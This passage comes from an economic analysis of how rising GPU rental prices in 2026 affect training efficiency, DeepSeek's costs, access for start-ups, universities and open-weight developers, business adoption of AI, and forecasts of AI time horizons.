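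Lower precision means storing each parameter with fewer bits. Kimi K2.6, the model in the previous section's example, uses 4 bits per parameter. At 16 bits it would take up 2,000 gigabytes rather than 500, and the rack would need 3.5 milliseconds rather than 0.87 to move the parameters for each token. A developer that already uses 4 bits has little left to gain from lower precision, because even a model with one bit per parameter would only be four times smaller.

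Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues use an estimate from earlier studies that this design halves the training compute needed for a given result. In their study of prices, Gundlach and colleagues found that sparse models were often the cheapest open-weight models at medium and high levels of performance, while dense models, which use every parameter for every token, were cheaper at the lowest level. Most of the sparse models were newer, so other improvements probably account for part of their advantage.

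Finally, developers can compress the KV cache, which helps most with long prompts. DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the cache of its V2 model was 93 percent smaller than that of its earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

The method that saves the most money depends on which resource has become expensive. A sparse model needs less arithmetic than a dense model of equal quality, but it usually needs more memory to hold all its parameters. When memory is scarce, as it was in 2026, lower precision and a smaller cache are more useful than sparsity.

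Leading developers were already using all these methods before prices rose. They can apply the methods more widely, but a company that has already halved its compute needs with a sparse model can't halve them again the same way.

### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

People who believe that scarcity leads to invention often cite DeepSeek. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek priced each GPU-hour at $2, for a total of $5.6 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules.

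The $5.6 million excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments. If the final run was 10 to 23 percent of DeepSeek's research compute, as it was at OpenAI and MiniMax, the total was about $24 million to $56 million. That is still far less than the billions OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024.

DeepSeek clearly developed some of its methods in response to the export rules. Its engineers limited how many machines each token's data could be sent to and programmed the chips to keep calculating while data was in transit. A company with H100s would have had less reason to do this work. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

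But this engineering explains only a small part of the low cost. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Each H800 therefore performed about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a third of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, which is within the normal range for large training runs. DeepSeek's engineers kept their chips about as busy as other developers did, despite slower connections between them, but the run was cheap mainly because V3 needed so few operations. V3's sparse design and training data would be useful to developers with any kind of chip.

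Whether V3 was unusually efficient for its time depends on the comparison. It looks far ahead of any trend next to Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which came out only five months earlier and took about ten times as much compute. But that model was dense, at a time when some other developers had already moved to sparse ones. OpenAI's GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or six times as much as V3. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year, V3 should have needed about a seventh as much compute as GPT-4 to match it. V3 used slightly more than that, but it was also a better model than the original GPT-4, so it was probably somewhat ahead of this trend.

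Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek-V3 was an expected point on the existing trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes his guess that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. Amodei supports export controls and runs a competing company, but the comparison with GPT-4 is roughly consistent with his claim.

The export controls probably explain how DeepSeek got good performance from H800s, but they are a weak explanation for V3's overall efficiency, because developers with better chips were improving at a similar rate. The controls also put more pressure on DeepSeek than a price rise would have. DeepSeek could not legally buy the best chips at any price, while a developer facing 40 percent higher rents can still get chips by paying more.

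### How fast training methods improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes hundreds of language models published between 2012 and 2023. It estimates that algorithmic progress cut the pretraining compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 22,000 over that period.

Later estimates use different methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular improvements, then extrapolated the results to larger models. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* analyzed the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, measured how quickly later models reduced the compute needed to match earlier ones.

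| Evidence | Yearly improvement in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Small model with fixed size and data, 2019–2026 | 1.6× |
| Experiments extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Published language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Amodei's guess, 2025 | 4× |
| Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training, 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

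The high estimates include improvements that the low ones leave out, such as better data and reinforcement learning. Companies catching up can also train on a stronger model's answers, which the first company to reach a capability can't do.

All these figures are uncertain. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study and wrote Epoch AI's later article, acknowledges that the study assumed every developer's methods were equally good at any given time. Correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine. Models tuned for particular benchmarks may also seem more efficient than they are in ordinary use.

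### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues found that most improvements to training methods were small. They tested changes such as better optimizers (the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training) one at a time. Each saved less than half the compute, and together they tended to save less than their separate effects suggested.

Most of the gain came from two changes that matter more in larger runs. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which is behind nearly all current language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a ratio of about 350, not counting later improvements to the Transformer.

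The other large gain came from the Chinchilla scaling law, which showed that developers had been making models too big and training them on too little text. Correcting this improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes together account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct.

Developers with little compute benefited much less. For runs of 10^16 FLOP, methods improved perhaps twentyfold over a decade, less than the 32-fold gain expected from Moore's law.

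If these results are right, some of what analysts call algorithmic progress comes from growing compute. A developer that trains larger models each year with the same Transformer design can appear to get steadily more efficient compared with an LSTM. When expensive chips slow the growth of its compute, this apparent progress slows too. A forecaster who expects efficiency to improve threefold a year regardless of compute growth would then underestimate the effect of a price shock.

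The evidence has serious weaknesses. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results for large models are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had earlier looked for improvements that grow with scale and found them negligible in their data. The newer study's experiments are more direct than comparisons of published models, but they are far smaller than the training runs that matter to forecasters.

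Better data is another possible explanation. According to Epoch AI, models improved a great deal in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue. When chips become more expensive, spending on data becomes relatively more attractive, and this kind of progress could continue even if compute grows slowly.

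### Whether finding better methods takes compute

Developers usually test a new method by training models with it, so expensive compute makes research more expensive too. Some methods show their value only in large experiments, so a developer that cuts its large experiments may never discover such methods.

Researchers are also using more compute for their own coding assistants. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A developer short of chips could have people do some of this coding instead, but it would take longer.

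Nobody knows how well additional researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but the results were inconclusive.

Small experiments can still produce useful ideas. Improvements like those in the NanoGPT contest have made training a small model about 30 times more efficient since 2019, according to Gundlach. Eight H100s rent for about $19 an hour at March 2026 rates for one-year contracts, so many people can afford to take part. However, the contest's founder expects that some of the winning tricks won't work on larger models.

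Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that methods may work best in large runs because developers have had fast-growing compute. A company that expects ten times more compute in two years has little reason to look for methods that work best with today's amount. If compute stayed scarce for many years, researchers could look for methods that suit smaller runs, and progress might recover. A shock that ends in 2027 or 2028 gives them less reason to do so, since their next models will probably have much more compute.

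### How much extra progress high prices could cause

Efficiency has improved quickly without high prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that inference efficiency improved threefold per year in 2024 and 2025, when H100 rents were mostly falling.

As a rough estimate based on Popp's results, a 40 percent price rise would increase work on efficiency by 4 percent in the second year and 13 percent in the long run. If progress is proportional to this work, a yearly improvement in efficiency of 3× would become 3.1× in the second year and about 3.4× eventually.

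A developer with a fixed budget would also lose about 30 percent of the compute for its experiments. A few percent more effort is unlikely to make up for that, so expensive compute probably slows such a developer's discovery of new methods. A company that pays the higher prices and keeps its experiments at full size could progress slightly faster than it otherwise would have. Both can get a one-time saving by applying known methods more widely.

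### When efficiency increases demand for chips

Even large efficiency gains may not make chips cheap again, because they can increase demand for compute. Economists call this a rebound effect. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because steam power had become worthwhile for more purposes.

The same can happen with AI. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed per token, and providers pass the whole saving on to customers. The effect on rents depends on how strongly customers respond to lower token prices:

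rent after ÷ rent before = g^((e − 1) ÷ (e + s))

Here g is the efficiency gain (2 in this example). When token prices fall by 1 percent, customers use e percent more tokens, and when rents rise by 1 percent, chip owners supply s percent more compute. With s at 0.5, the results are:

| Customer response (e) | Rent | Compute in use | Cost per token | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −16% | −65% | +68% |
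| 1.0 | No change | No change | −50% | +100% |
| 1.5 | +19% | +9% | −41% | +118% |

If e is greater than 1, the more efficient method raises the rent on chips. Customers still benefit because the cost per token falls by 41 percent even after the rent increase.

The data are too poor to show whether e is above 1 for AI. In November 2026, paid token use rose 79 percent while average token prices fell 39 percent, which would make e about 1.2 if the price cuts caused all the growth. But token use was already growing quickly. If it would have grown 21 percent that month without the price cuts, a rate of about tenfold a year, e was only about 0.8. Customers were also switching between models, so one month's figures aren't enough to estimate e reliably.

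Developers also create a rebound when they spend efficiency gains on better models. For example, a company that halves the cost of running a model can let the next one reason for twice as long. In their study of prices, Gundlach and colleagues found that roughly half of the progress on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on inference.

Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its stock market value on January 27, 2025, as DeepSeek's success made investors worry that efficient models would need fewer chips. But AI chip designers more than doubled their spending on components that year. That doesn't prove that efficiency increased demand, because developers' budgets were growing quickly for other reasons. H100 rental prices also kept falling until October, so any extra demand from efficiency was too weak to raise them at first.

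A rebound affects developers differently depending on whether they have the new method. In the last row of the table, a developer with the method pays 19 percent more per GPU-hour but needs half as many hours. A developer without it pays the same higher rent and needs as many hours as before.

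## Who loses access when compute becomes expensive

Higher compute prices can reduce the number of developers who can afford to train anything close to the most advanced models, without delaying those models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic bought more compute in 2026 even as rental prices rose, but a start-up with a fixed budget could only buy less. A price shock can therefore delay when many developers have a capability, even if it doesn't change when that capability first appears.

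### How capabilities spread

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper compute and better training methods. A given capability costs less to train, so more developers can afford it (the access effect), and a given budget trains a better model (the performance effect). Large investors benefit from the performance effect too, so they are usually first to reach new capabilities, while smaller developers gain access to existing ones.

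Changes in training costs can greatly affect who has access. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The model also works in reverse. Suppose a new capability costs $100 million to train, and this cost falls by a factor of 4.5 a year (1.49 from better chips times 3 from better methods). A developer with $10 million can then afford it about 18 months after the leader. A price shock changes this as follows:

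| Case | Delay for the leader | Smaller developer's lag |
|---|---|---|
| No shock | None | 18 months |
| Prices rise 40 percent, both budgets stay fixed | 2.7 months | 18 months |
| Prices rise 40 percent, only the leader raises its budget to match | None | 21 months |
| Chips stop improving, both budgets stay fixed | Grows every year | 25 months |

If every developer pays the higher price from a fixed budget, each is delayed by the same 2.7 months and the lag between the leader and the others stays the same. The lag grows when the leader has new revenue to spend and the others don't. A trend shock increases the lag even with fixed budgets, because the smaller developer has to wait longer for the cost to fall tenfold.

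The real lag may be longer than in this example. In 2022, two years after OpenAI released GPT-3, Mosaic claimed it could match the model for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year rather than 4.5. Pilz and colleagues also point out that leading developers increasingly keep their methods secret and raise their budgets faster than others do.

Smaller developers can catch up fully where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the leaders have almost nothing left to gain. For such tasks, higher compute prices only delay when everyone has a good enough model.

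### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served smaller developers, open-weight models and other kinds of AI, such as Instagram's recommendation systems. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had less than 4 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 16 million in operation.

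The leading companies' share of compute could grow quickly. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

Everyone else would still gain compute during those five years, but more slowly each year. On the same assumptions, the compute left for others would grow by a factor of 2.75 in the first year and only 1.3 in the fifth. These rates could not continue for a sixth year, because the two companies would need more compute than would exist.

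More recent data suggest this could happen sooner. Suppose the two companies' compute grows 3.5-fold a year, in line with the growth Epoch AI measured in their spending, and the world's compute grows 2.5-fold, the recent rate for newly sold chips. Their share of the world's compute would then rise from 20 to 80 percent in about four years, or about two if they also get the usual improvement in price-performance.

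A share of 80 percent is still unlikely. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, so the other two companies could reach 80 percent only by renting a large part of that third from them. Google rents chips to Anthropic but also needs chips for its own models and products.

Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, their compute can't grow much faster than chip production. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it every year would then require the world to more than double its annual spending on chips and data centers each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise, frontier compute grows more slowly, and the leaders keep their lead in compute but stop widening it.

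### Why expensive compute can favor the best model

In the 1960s the economists Armen Alchian and William Allen observed that adding the same cost to a good product and a mediocre one makes the good one relatively cheaper. If a good apple and a mediocre one cost the same to ship, distant customers have more reason than local ones to order the good one.

Compute can work like shipping. Suppose two models use the same amount of compute per task. The strong model's developer adds $2.00 to the cost of compute, and the weak model's developer adds $0.50:

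| Compute per task | Strong model | Weak model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | 2.0 |
| $1.40 | $3.40 | $1.90 | 1.8 |
| $4.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 | 1.3 |
| $10.00 | $12.00 | $10.50 | 1.1 |

At $10.00 of compute per task, few customers would choose the weak model to save 12 percent. If the weak model often fails and has to try again, it uses more compute, which makes the strong model an even better choice. But a 40 percent rise, like the one in the table's second row, changes the ratio only slightly.

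The result reverses if the strong model needs much more compute. If it used eight times as much as the weak one, its price would rise from 6.7 to 7.2 times the weak model's when the price of compute doubled. More expensive compute makes the strong model relatively cheaper only when compute is a smaller share of its price than of the weak model's. That is often true when a leading developer with a wide margin competes with companies that host open-weight models at thin margins.

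Customers did not move toward the strongest models in 2026. In Ramp's data, the most advanced models lost share in August and September. But token prices were falling at the time, so customers were not yet paying the higher compute costs the argument depends on.

### Start-ups

For a start-up, contract terms can be a bigger obstacle than the hourly price. In the spring of 2026, CoreWeave raised its prices by 20 percent and its minimum contract from one year to three. SemiAnalysis reported that some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single eight-GPU servers, and that customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s that Amazon could take back at any time.

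By December, customers who wanted B300s had to commit for two years and pay 25 to 30 percent up front, according to Aran Khanna, quoted in *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026). Khanna runs Archera, which insures such commitments, so he has an interest in making them sound risky. At the late-November price of $10.87 an hour per GPU, 64 B300s would cost $12.2 million over two years. The start-up would have to pay $3.0 million to $3.7 million of that before using them, though a long contract would probably have a lower hourly rate.

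Start-ups with rich investors can keep their access to compute when it becomes expensive. The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment* reported in September that the company behind the AI assistant Instinct was in talks to raise $1 billion as it dealt with limited compute. Some companies that rent GPUs and resell access to them have begun buying their own chips because they can't find enough to rent, according to The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips*. Nvidia's revenue-sharing deals with neoclouds are also meant to give start-ups access to GPUs they could not otherwise afford, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later*.

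Long contracts can also leave a start-up with more compute than it needs. Roman Chernin, a co-founder of the neocloud Nebius, said at a panel hosted by The Information that start-ups signed three- and four-year deals during an earlier shortage without knowing whether they would survive that long.

*Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes reports that start-ups were trying to sublet servers in late 2026, including a well-known one that earned tens of millions of dollars a month. Rents on some long-term leases had reportedly fallen 30 to 40 percent within a few weeks. The evidence comes largely from brokers, and the main rental indices had held fairly steady. If the reports are right, start-ups that waited may soon find GPUs on easier terms, while those that signed at the peak keep paying the old rates.

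### University researchers

Pilz and colleagues cite earlier research on a "compute divide" between industry and universities, a gap that existed long before 2026. A research group with $100,000 could rent about 59,000 H100-hours at the one-year contract rate of October 2025, but only about 43,000 at the rate of March 2026. At 25 percent utilization, the largest training run it could afford would fall from 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP to 3.8 × 10^22.

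Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. The group could afford about 1/110 of that before the price rise and 1/150 after it. It could not train a competitive language model at either price, so the main effect of the rise is that it can run only fewer or smaller experiments. A university that owns its GPUs isn't affected until it has to replace them.

The loss of access may hardly affect the capabilities of frontier models. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small research groups to explore uses that companies ignore, because their interests are broader than commercial ones. If so, expensive compute would reduce the variety of AI research more than it would slow the leading developers.

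### Uses that earn little per GPU

When rents rise, the first uses to disappear should be those that earn the least per GPU-hour. Suppose a company sells short AI-generated videos for 10 cents each, and each takes one minute to generate on a B200. The GPU brings in $6.00 an hour, which would have covered the hourly rent of $5.52 on SemiAnalysis' index in early September 2026 but not the $6.62 of early December.

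When compute becomes expensive, a company can keep running an application that seems trivial if it earns enough money. Third-party estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute went to recommending posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Those recommendations bring in most of Meta's revenue, so Meta can afford to pay more to rent chips than many AI start-ups can.

The winter price rise had not ended video generation, which was still adding to demand in early 2026. But even large developers were dropping projects. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that spring that the company was not pursuing some things because it lacked compute. Outsiders can't easily count such losses because many of these products are never released.

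### Chinese developers

Chinese developers face limits on what they can buy as well as higher prices. Besides the ban on using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centers, Parekh describes US efforts to stop them from using smuggled chips and from training their models on the answers of American models.

They have nevertheless produced strong models with little training compute. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, a score of 148 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, although the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

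Better methods alone would not explain this. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match GPT-5 should have fallen by less than half in that time. Chinese engineers' skill at saving compute, as at DeepSeek, probably explains some of the difference, and training on stronger models' answers may explain more. If so, a successful crackdown on such copying could hurt Chinese developers more than a 40 percent rise in compute rental prices.

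The autumn restrictions are too recent to have affected most models released in 2026. Developers plan and train models months before release, so any effect is more likely to appear in 2027.

### People who run models at home

People who run models on their own computers don't pay to rent GPUs, but they need enough memory to hold the model. The largest version of Google's open-weight Gemma 4 in Epoch AI's data has 31 billion parameters and takes up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter, while Kimi K2.6 takes up 500 gigabytes.

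Willison expects AI's demand for high-bandwidth memory to limit the supply of memory for consumer devices for several years. The shortage has already affected smartphones that cost less than $100, which are especially important in Africa and South Asia. An AI boom can therefore make it harder for people who buy these phones to get online.

If the price of computer memory rose 250 percent, as it did for one common type of phone memory in the year to early 2026, 64 gigabytes that had cost $200 would cost $700. The extra $500 would buy 125 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 at Moonshot's list price. Most people would save money by using a hosted model, but they would have to send their data to another company.

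In August 2025, before the price rise, models that fit on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind frontier models in performance, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This lag should grow if people keep old machines longer or buy new ones with less memory. Someone who already owns a suitable computer can still download each year's better small models for free.

### Whether open-weight models are falling behind

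Open-weight models are the best test of the claim that expensive compute concentrates AI in a few companies. Anyone can use them without paying for the training. If only the leading companies could keep up with rising prices, open-weight models should fall further behind those companies' models.

They fell slightly further behind in early 2026. Epoch AI put their average lag at about three months in October 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gives a lag of about four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

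In the cost example above, a 40 percent price rise that only the leader could afford added 2.7 months to the smaller developer's lag. The measured increase was only one month, and it may have had nothing to do with prices. A few releases can change such an average by a month, and developers had probably trained some of the models before rents rose.

Other researchers measure the lag between open and closed models differently. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) finds the earliest closed model that scored as high as a given open model on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed models of each period.

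| Measure | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | May 2026 | About 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agent tasks | August 2026 | 4.8 and 6 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

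The longer lags at the bottom of the table don't show that the overall gap grew, because the two autumn figures each cover a single skill. Cloutier and colleagues found the gap shrinking. Open models needed 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, but 4.8 and 6 months to match two leading models from late 2025.

Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of open models, since developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the combined benchmarks, but Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Fable for their daily work. Leading companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models understate their lead.

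Users of open-weight models avoid the cost of training, but someone still has to pay for the chips that run the models. Hosting of these models grew rapidly despite high chip rents. By August 2026 one hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

The evidence up to October 2026 gives little support to the claim that high prices were concentrating capabilities. Capabilities could become more concentrated if the companies that release open models can no longer afford to train them, or decide not to release their best ones.

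### Whether high prices slowed adoption

The share of businesses that pay for AI kept rising in 2026. It passed half by September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives Ramp's figure for that month as 55.9 percent. Ramp counts any business that paid for AI during the month, so a company that cut its spending by 90 percent would still count as a user.

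Spending is a better indicator of a slowdown, but it depends on a few heavy users. The top 1 percent of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July, more than 600 times as much as the typical company, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). The typical company therefore spent about $12 per employee or less. Higher prices could lead many such companies to stop using AI with little effect on total spending.

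Growth in spending by Ramp's customers slowed in the autumn, though Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, notes that October's total was still a record. The payment company Stripe tracks the revenue of nearly 20,000 AI businesses. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, reports that their revenue growth slowed from an annual rate of 140 percent to about 80 percent in the 13 weeks to November 8.

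The timing of the stall in spending fits the autumn rise in GPU rents, but higher prices for customers can't be the cause, because token prices were falling. If a provider halves its prices and its customers use twice as many tokens, their spending stays flat. Faisal likewise attributes the stall partly to falling prices.

In Stripe's data, revenue at the median AI business rose 41 percent over the year, compared with 103 percent for the whole group, so larger companies were growing faster. But the median company's growth was steady throughout 2026, even in the months when GPU rents rose most. The index compares the same businesses over time, so it could miss start-ups that closed or never opened because they couldn't get GPUs.

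So far, no measured slowdown in adoption can be attributed to the price of compute. Shortages may still have reduced use through providers' usage limits, but payment data wouldn't show this because they don't include the requests customers would have made without those limits.

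## How to estimate the delay to AI capabilities

A price rise delays a developer by the time it takes to make up for the lost compute. A leading developer whose compute quadruples every year can do this in a few months, while a university with a flat budget has to wait for chips to improve.

### A one-off price rise

Suppose a developer has an amount of compute C, which grows by a factor of g each year. After t years it has C × g^t. If the price of compute jumps by a factor of p and the developer keeps its spending plans unchanged, it has C × g^t ÷ p instead. It reaches every level of compute later than planned, and the delay is the time its compute takes to grow by a factor of p:

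delay in years = ln(p) ÷ ln(g)

When compute grows fourfold a year, a 40 percent price rise costs 0.24 years (0.336 ÷ 1.386), or about three months. A doubling of the price costs six months. The delay is longer for developers whose compute grows more slowly:

| Yearly growth in compute | Price rises 20 percent | Price rises 40 percent | Price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49× | 5.5 months | 10.1 months | 20.9 months |
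| 2.5× | 2.4 months | 4.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 4× | 1.6 months | 2.9 months | 6.0 months |
| 6× | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 4.6 months |

The first row describes a university whose budget never grows, so that it gets more compute only because chips improve.

These are delays in compute, and the delay in capabilities can be shorter because training methods also improve. If methods become three times as efficient each year regardless of compute, a developer whose compute grows fourfold a year gets a combined twelvefold improvement, and makes up for a 40 percent price rise in 1.6 months. If finding better methods takes compute, the price rise slows that work too, and the delay moves back toward three months.

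The formula also assumes that the price stays above its old path. Once the price returns to that path, the developer can buy as much compute as it had planned, and its later models are delayed only because it ran fewer experiments while prices were high.

### When price-performance stops improving

A trend shock causes a delay that keeps growing. In the first section's example, compute that had been growing fourfold a year grows only 2.7-fold if price-performance stops improving. To compare the two rates, a forecaster takes logarithms, because growth multiplies from year to year:

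ln(2.7) ÷ ln(4) = 0.72

The developer now advances at 72 percent of its old speed. It reaches a level of compute that was a year away almost 5 months late, and one that was three years away 14 months late. The delay is longer for more distant milestones because the developer spends more time at the slower speed.

Each year of the stall puts the developer another 3.4 months behind, so about ten months without better chips causes the same delay as a lasting 40 percent price rise. If price-performance still improves, but only by a factor of 1.2 a year, the developer loses 1.8 months per year.

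### From compute to time horizons

Most forecasters want to predict AI capabilities rather than compute. A common measure of capability is the time horizon, which the research nonprofit METR uses to track AI models on software tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected this measure to compute with two equations. The first is:

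time horizon = F(A × C)

C is training compute, and A is a multiplier for the quality of the training methods. If A doubles, a developer gets the same result from half the compute. F is an unknown function that turns this "effective compute" into a time horizon. The second equation describes how fast methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve.

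If experimental compute keeps growing at a steady rate, growth in A settles at λ ÷ β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute. Combining the two equations then gives:

growth in time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth in research compute

Both growth rates are logarithmic, and γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1 percent. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model implies that γ is constant. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too.

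Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these numbers, if compute grows fourfold a year, time horizons grow 3.4-fold a year, or double every 6.8 months. METR had measured a doubling time of about seven months.

A one-off price rise has the same long-run effect in this model as in the simple formula. When prices rise 40 percent, the developer at first loses only training compute, which sets it back about 1.5 months. Its methods then gradually fall behind, and the delay approaches 2.9 months. If λ is 1, half of this adjustment happens in the first six months.

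### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for models trained with the same methods. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open-weight models that come in several sizes, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They fitted one common slope to 30 data points from several benchmarks. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for differences between families and benchmarks.

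The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for their size. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by using the compute that a model with the ideal ratio of text to size would have needed to reach the same loss. R² then rose to 0.949.

The test supports the model only weakly. It covers two families, and the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. A curve that flattens with scale fits slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972. The slope also comes from models released before developers began spending heavily on reinforcement learning, so it may not apply to current models.

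### The forecast for 2033

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, as reported by The Information. In these projections, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. If compute kept growing at its historical rate, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that point in 2033. For month-long tasks at 80 percent reliability, the delay would be seven years. If the returns to compute diminish as in the curve that fits better, the delay for week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability would increase from two years to seven.

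This forecast models slower spending, not higher chip prices. To convert OpenAI's spending into operations, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, which a price shock would change. Their website for trying out other spending paths makes the same assumption. To study a price shock there, a forecaster has to divide the planned spending by the new price of compute and enter the result in FLOP.

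A compute price shock would add to the delay. If price-performance stopped improving, time horizons that had doubled every seven months would double every 9.8 months, even if spending kept growing at its old rate.

### Whether compute can explain the recent speed-up

The model's first assumption, that time horizons grow at a constant rate, already looked doubtful two months after the paper appeared. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and gave three doubling times:

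| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 89 days |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

If compute alone had caused the change from 7 to 3.6 months, the logarithmic growth rate of compute would have had to rise by a factor of 1.9. A developer that used to quadruple its compute every year would have had to increase it about fifteenfold every year.

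No leading developer came close to that. With the usual improvement in price-performance, the spending growth Epoch AI measured would have increased Anthropic's compute about sixfold a year and OpenAI's 4.5-fold. The increases were probably smaller in 2026 because rents were higher. Even sixfold growth gives a doubling time of 5.2 months in the model. Anthropic's growth rate also stayed roughly the same over the period, so it can't explain why progress sped up.

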